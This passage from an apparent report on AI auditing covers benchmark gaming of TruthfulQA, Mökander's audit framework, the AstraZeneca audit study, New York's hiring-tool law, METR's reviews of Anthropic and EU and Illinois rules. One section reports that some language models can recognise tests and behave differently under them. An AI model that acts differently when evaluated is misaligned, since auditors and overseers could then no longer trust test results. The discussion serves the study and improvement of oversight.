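Avoiding popular myths is only a small part of telling the real world from possible ones. A model could correctly answer every question about such myths and still invent a qualification when it summarises a CV. Mökander and colleagues warn that a high score does not show that a model will be truthful in a specialised field.

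A model can also score well for reasons that have little to do with truth. *Gaming TruthfulQA* (TurnTrout, 2025) showed that a simple decision tree could reach 79.6% on the original multiple-choice version without seeing the questions. Several wrong answers might paraphrase one another, for instance, so a test-taker could rule them out together. The benchmark's creators responded with *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA*, in which the model chooses between one correct and one incorrect answer.

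The wording of answers in the new version also gives clues about which are true. Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026), in *Judging by the Cover*, gave a simple statistical classifier six facts about the wording of each answer, such as its length and how many negative words it contained. Without the questions, the classifier correctly sorted 68.9% of the answers into true and false, compared with 50% for guessing. The count of negative words helped most, and without it accuracy fell to 62.5%. This is partly because the questions ask about myths, so the true answer is often "no". The experiment shows that a shortcut exists, but it doesn't show that any particular language model uses it.

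Namjoo and colleagues also released a reduced set of 476 questions in which the six features reveal almost nothing. This improves the benchmark but doesn't help if a model has already seen the answers. *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (2026) reports evidence of this contamination in TruthfulQA. According to Namjoo and colleagues, current models come close to the human score on the two-answer version, so the test no longer separates them well. It is also hard to tell how much of the improvement since 2022 is due to truthfulness.

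The problem extends well beyond one benchmark. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) reviewed 445 conference articles on language-model benchmarks and warns that a weak link between a test and what it is meant to measure can mislead researchers and policymakers.

Mökander and colleagues reply that courts decide what is true every day without settling the philosophy of truth, and that some measures are better than others even if none is perfect. This answers the philosophical objection, but TruthfulQA's problems are mostly practical, and they get worse when developers have a reason to optimize for the score. An auditor of the hiring model would learn more by having people compare a few hundred of its summaries of unpublished CVs with the originals.

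### What changed in 2024

Mökander, Curl and Kshirsagar (2024), in *A Blueprint for Auditing Generative AI*, extend the approach to systems that produce images, audio and code as well as text. They keep the three layers but drop the list of seven claims. The 2023 paper called collaboration with the developer necessary, whereas the 2024 paper says that it often makes governance audits most effective, which is easier to defend given what happened at Enron.

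The chapter also drops truthfulness from the suggested model audit, leaving performance, information security and robustness as examples of characteristics to assess. Truthfulness is hard to measure in a picture. But the chapter still relies on model and application audits to deal with misinformation, and none of the three remaining characteristics is a direct measure of it.

Mökander and colleagues also acknowledge that any fixed auditing procedure will become outdated as systems grow more autonomous and adaptable. For example, an auditor can check the hiring assistant's summary against a CV, but if the assistant also emails applicants and books interviews, a mistake may emerge only from a long series of actions that each look reasonable.

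### When a model behaves differently under test

A model audit is useful only if the model behaves in the test roughly as it will elsewhere. Mökander and colleagues' comparison with Volkswagen is imperfect here. Volkswagen's engineers wrote the software that recognised an emissions test, so people inside the company knew about it, and a governance auditor with access to staff and documents might have found out. A language model could learn to behave differently under test without anyone intending it, so an auditor could not uncover the behaviour by interviewing the engineer who designed it.

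Researchers have since found that some language models can distinguish tests from ordinary use, and sometimes behave differently as a result. A clean model audit is therefore weaker evidence than it was in 2023. Auditors can make tests harder to detect, for instance by using real requests from earlier products. They can also compare test results with the model's behaviour after launch, much as researchers caught Volkswagen by measuring its cars' emissions on the road. But monitoring after launch finds a problem only once people have been exposed to it, and only if the harm shows up in the records.

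### Models that nobody has released

The blueprint places the model audit before release, and the application audit covers products that other companies build. But a developer can use a new model on its own code and research before releasing it, so the model may already have done harm by the time the auditor arrives. If the developer uses the model this way and never releases it, no release triggers a model audit, and an application auditor has no outside product to examine.

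The governance layer partly fills this gap. Mökander and colleagues would give governance auditors enough access to examine the safeguards around high-risk projects that developers may prefer not to discuss in public. An auditor could ask which employees may use an unreleased model, what computer systems it can reach, who reviews its actions and who can shut it down. An outsider could not learn as much from a finished product. But a governance auditor reviews procedures and does not test the model, so a company could have sensible rules for a model whose dangerous abilities nobody has measured.

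The simplest fix would be to require a model audit before a developer first uses a model for significant work inside the company, and to treat important internal tools as applications. Developers train too many experimental versions to audit them all, so the requirement could apply only to models that are much more capable than their predecessors, or that can change important code or reach sensitive systems.

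## What has happened when AI audits were carried out or required by law?

Mökander's closest study of a working audit came before the language-model blueprint. For 12 months, he and Floridi followed the pharmaceutical company AstraZeneca as it prepared for and underwent an outside audit of its use of AI. In *Operationalising AI governance through ethics-based auditing*, Mökander and Floridi (2022) found that the main difficulties were those any large company has in getting its divisions to follow a common rule, and had little to do with algorithms.

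### The audit at AstraZeneca

AstraZeneca employed more than 76,000 people and used AI to search for new drugs, read medical images and sort reports of side effects. In November 2020 its board published principles for data and AI, covering privacy and security, transparency, fairness, accountability and human oversight. The company then turned these principles into a compliance document, wrote an online guide for staff, set up a board to review high-risk uses, and commissioned the audit. Each business area could set its own procedures as long as they fitted the principles.

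Mökander and Floridi joined weekly meetings, read working documents and listened while the auditors questioned staff. They also interviewed 18 people, for one to two hours at a time. The audit was ethics-based in Mökander's sense, with the company's own principles as the baseline. But he and Floridi only observed it and did not design it, so the study is not a trial of his own framework.

The auditor was a large professional services firm, which the researchers agreed not to name. It worked for 14 weeks in the last quarter of 2021, reviewing the company's overall governance and looking more closely at selected projects. It relied on interviews and documents for both, and examined no source code, datasets or model outputs. This surprised some of the staff, one of whom said, "I don't see what this has to do with AI?"

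Mökander and Floridi argue in defense of the approach that companies are more willing to open their procedures than their code, and that better procedures can improve systems that haven't been built yet. But they accept that such an audit cannot verify claims about how a system affects people over time. At the invented lender, the audit could show that analysts had to test for bias and had filed the paperwork, but not whether the scoring system treated applicants unfairly.

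### What got in the way

Staff disagreed about which systems the principles covered. Internal auditors worried that a narrow definition of AI would let risks go unnoticed, while some managers and statisticians thought a broad one would add paperwork to methods the industry had used for years. "We are not doing any AI projects," said one manager, whose team did large-scale statistical analysis.

AstraZeneca dealt with this by listing examples. Its rules exclude an ordinary significance test but cover an automated test that assigns patients to different arms of a clinical trial. The company then rates each covered system as low, medium or high risk, depending on the harm it could do and how far it acts without human judgement.

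The list was practical, but it didn't give AstraZeneca a full inventory of its AI systems, so the auditors depended on the business to identify and select projects for closer review. Mökander and Floridi mention this only briefly, but it may be the audit's most serious weakness. An auditor learns much less from a sample the company helped choose than from a random one, because managers may put forward the projects they are proudest of, or the ones they remember. Nothing in the study suggests that anyone at AstraZeneca hid a bad project, but the audit could not have ruled it out.

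Standards also varied between business areas. The research division built many of its own systems and had a central office to manage its data. The commercial division mostly used analytics software for selling, and its data work was scattered. Researchers tended to think of risks to patients, whereas commercial staff thought of money and contracts. Mökander and Floridi recommend that auditors check compliance with fixed rules the same way everywhere, but adapt their open-ended questions to each area. The company would then have to be careful when comparing answers from different areas.

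Many AstraZeneca employees were also busy with other things. The company took more than six months to agree on its principles and another year to spread them internally. Even during the audit, people in some parts of the company had not heard of the compliance document.

Suppliers were harder still to deal with. AstraZeneca's rules call for robust, inclusive datasets. For systems built in-house, the auditors could ask how staff had collected and cleaned the data, but neither they nor AstraZeneca had full information about the data that outside suppliers had used. One employee, who had tried and failed to get a partner's data, told the auditors to ask the partner.

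Mökander and Floridi warn that a company that applies strict rules only to what it builds itself has a reason to outsource its riskier projects. They recommend adding ethical requirements to purchasing procedures and partnership contracts. The gap left by rules that cover only in-house systems has probably widened since 2021, because many companies now build products on language models they cannot inspect.

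### What changed, and what it cost

The audit led to changes before the auditors arrived. Managers talked to their teams about the principles, and business areas developed procedures so they would have something to show. Some interviewees thought preparing for the audit was becoming the main focus. One had to remind the team that they were doing this "to do the right thing" and not because of the audit. Governance projects can also bring a department money and authority, so it may welcome an audit for reasons unrelated to the findings.

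During the audit, the auditors asked open-ended questions instead of working through a yes-or-no checklist. Mökander and Floridi thought the audit was most fruitful when AstraZeneca's experts and the auditors discussed how to measure a particular model's properties, because they had to examine what they meant by words like "fair".

AstraZeneca's audit took around 2,000 person-hours, about a year's work for one person, and Mökander and colleagues call it relatively light-touch. Preparing for it took more work. About four full-time staff coordinated AI governance during 2020 and 2021. If they did so for both full years, at 2,000 hours a year each, that comes to 16,000 hours, or eight times the audit. AstraZeneca would have needed to do much of this work to put its principles into practice even without an auditor. Still, judging by these figures, a company with no AI rules should expect to spend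 far more time creating them than having somebody check them. The audit would also have taken longer if it had included testing the models.

Mökander and Floridi argue that audits can pay for themselves by catching faults early. They cite an estimate that a software bug can cost up to 15 times as much to fix during testing as during design. They did not measure any such savings at AstraZeneca.

Mökander and colleagues did not measure whether AstraZeneca's systems became safer or fairer. They say they recorded the obstacles to auditing, not its effects on AI systems. They had no measurements of the systems from before and after the audit, and no similar unaudited company for comparison. Their finding that the audit spurred change therefore refers to changes in meetings and procedures.

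Mökander and colleagues expect other large firms with published AI principles to face similar problems. That seems likely for disputes about scope and problems with suppliers' data. But AstraZeneca may have been better prepared than most, because drug companies have long-established procedures for safety, quality and data. A company that lets researchers watch it for a year may also be unusually confident about what they will see.

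AstraZeneca also funded Mökander's doctoral studentship, and the researchers got their access through that relationship. They disclose this and acknowledge that such funding can pressure researchers to produce findings the company wants. Oxford administered and paid out the money, and its ethics committee approved the research. The researchers set out their role as independent researchers, told everyone involved that the work would be constructively critical, and checked what employees told them against other sources.

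These safeguards are reasonable, and the paper includes unflattering details, such as the missing inventory. But several of the safeguards depend on the researchers' own conduct. Because the auditor is anonymous and wrote for AstraZeneca's managers, outsiders have little evidence for checking the account.

### New York City's hiring law

The later cases are useful for comparison because each involved deciding what the auditor would examine, how much access the auditor would have, who would choose the auditor, and what the public could read. However, they are not applications of Mökander's framework, and their organisers had other aims.

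New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, covers software that scores or ranks candidates for jobs and promotions. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must post a summary of the results and notify candidates about the tool. The auditor must not have helped develop or use the tool and must have no financial interest in the employer or the vendor, which rules out the arrangement Enron had with Andersen. But the employer or vendor still chooses and pays the auditor.

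This is a narrow form of application audit. The auditor calculates the rate at which the tool selects people of each sex and of each racial or ethnic group, then divides each rate by the highest rate. If a tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. The law requires the employer to publish the ratio but does not set a pass mark. The audit would miss the invented hiring assistant's problem with foreign degrees, because the law does not require a comparison by place of education.

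Few employers have published the required documents. Lucas Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, had 155 student investigators check the websites of 391 employers, and they found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Nobody can tell how many of the other employers broke the law, because it applies only if a tool substantially assists or replaces human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs does. AstraZeneca's audit raised a similar question of scope, but here an employer that decides its tool isn't covered avoids the audit altogether.

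The New York State Comptroller's office reviewed the city's enforcement in December 2025. The city department responsible had examined 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. The department relied mainly on complaints and had received only two in two years, which is unsurprising because rejected candidates are unlikely to know that software was involved.

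### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, tests advanced AI models and assesses the companies that build them. In 2026 it published several reviews of Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. No law required these reviews, and Anthropic gave METR access by agreement.

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined Anthropic's argument that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against their developers' intentions. Their best guess in October was that Anthropic was right about the risk as of July 2026, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

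METR based this review solely on the internal version of Anthropic's report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any part of the review, but it did neither, and METR made only minor changes in response to its comments. However, the public version of Anthropic's report left out examples that had made METR think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, so readers could not see all the evidence for METR's opinion. A veto matters even when a company does not use it, because the public may never hear about a review that the company has blocked.

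Two weeks later, METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which it had much more access. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks. At 40 hours a week, that is about 1,100 person-hours, not counting the time of Anthropic's own staff. METR interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and the use of AI. It took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models, mostly to analyse data.

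METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times. Bot Mutiny also reports that METR's estimate from one index of test scores ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how it analysed the data.

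With so wide a range, readers need to see the evidence, but Anthropic redacted a majority of what METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. That reason is plausible, but a company could give it for hiding almost anything about its research. METR did secure the right to report that Anthropic had redacted material and whether its findings depended on it. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers can therefore tell roughly how much they have to take on trust, but they still cannot check the conclusion.

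Access to private material revealed a discrepancy that an auditor could not have found from the public report alone. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, but not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that the private version of the report was less certain. Its central estimate was just below two, and it described a higher figure as plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

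Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI-accelerated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold for early warning. Five days after METR published the review, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had met its threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed. The timing alone does not show that METR's review prompted the statement.

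An earlier exchange shows how an auditor can influence a company openly. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, and expected the company to revise the public version. METR published its original review and an updated one, with an appendix on how they differed, whereas AstraZeneca's auditor left no such public record.

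METR also addressed a gap in the three-layered approach, which has no clear place for models that a company uses only internally. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot assessment of the AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. So outsiders can examine such systems when companies cooperate.

The table compares the four cases that are closest to finished audits.

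| Case | What the auditor examined | Access | Who chose the auditor | What the public can read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AstraZeneca, 2021 | Procedures and selected projects (governance) | Staff and documents | AstraZeneca | An academic study of the audit |
| New York hiring tools, from 2023 | Selection rates by group (application) | Hiring records or test data | Employer or vendor | A summary, if the employer posts it |
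| Anthropic, October 2026 | The company's case that risk was low (mainly governance) | Internal version of one report | Anthropic and METR, by agreement | The whole review |
| Anthropic, November 2026 | The pace of research and AI's share in it (governance) | Staff and extensive internal data | Anthropic and METR, by agreement | The conclusions, without most of the strongest evidence |

None of the four was a model audit. The two reviews of Anthropic also lacked a fixed baseline like the one New York's auditors had. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks it is too early to talk about "auditing" the risk of losing control of AI, because companies do not make standard claims that an outsider could verify and researchers have not agreed on how to measure the danger. On this view METR was doing a risk audit, which depends heavily on the auditor's judgement. The missing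 evidence therefore matters more than it would in New York, where anyone with the hiring records could recalculate the ratios.

### What the law requires of AI developers

In 2023 Mökander and colleagues complained that the draft EU AI Act included nothing like their governance and model audits. They thought it covered only something like the application layer, by requiring "conformity assessments" before a high-risk system goes on sale and a plan for monitoring it afterwards. In an earlier article, *Conformity Assessments and Post-Market Monitoring*, Mökander, Axente, Federico Casolari and Floridi had described the draft as a plan for Europe-wide AI auditing, though it used different terms. They had also asked for stronger safeguards where companies would assess themselves.

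The final Act, which became law in 2024, still lets most companies that develop high-risk systems carry out the conformity assessment themselves. This includes companies that develop systems for credit scoring and hiring. Outside bodies are involved mainly in assessing some biometric systems and products, such as medical devices, that already needed outside approval. If our invented lender built its own scoring system, it could therefore declare that the system met the rules without hiring an auditor. The duties for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026, but the Parliament and the Council agreed to move the date to December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit.

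The Act does more to regulate the models themselves. Since August 2025, developers of new general-purpose models have had to document how they trained and tested them and give information to companies that build on them. Developers of the most powerful models must also reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft, report serious incidents and test the models, including with deliberate attacks. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce these rules with fines. It can also demand access to a model and evaluate it, or appoint independent experts to do so.

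This addresses much of the 2023 complaint about model audits, except that the Act does not require the developer to bring in an outsider. The code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, goes further. Developers that sign its safety chapter agree to have independent evaluators test their most powerful models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they cannot find anyone qualified. But the code is voluntary, and Meta refused to sign it, though the company must still show that it complies with the Act. The complaint about governance audits still largely applies, because neither the Act nor the code makes developers undergo a regular outside audit of their procedures.

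Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, requires large developers of frontier models to undergo an independent audit every year from 2028. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), calls it the first state law to require such audits. California's legislature passed a similar requirement in 2024, but the governor vetoed the bill. The Illinois audits apply to the developer rather than to each product, so they come closest to Mökander's governance layer.

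No auditor has yet had to ask a developer for evidence under the Illinois law. When the audits begin, auditors will need at least the right to tell the public when a company has withheld something important, as METR negotiated. The state will also need staff to check whether the audits take place. New York City mostly relied on complaints for this.
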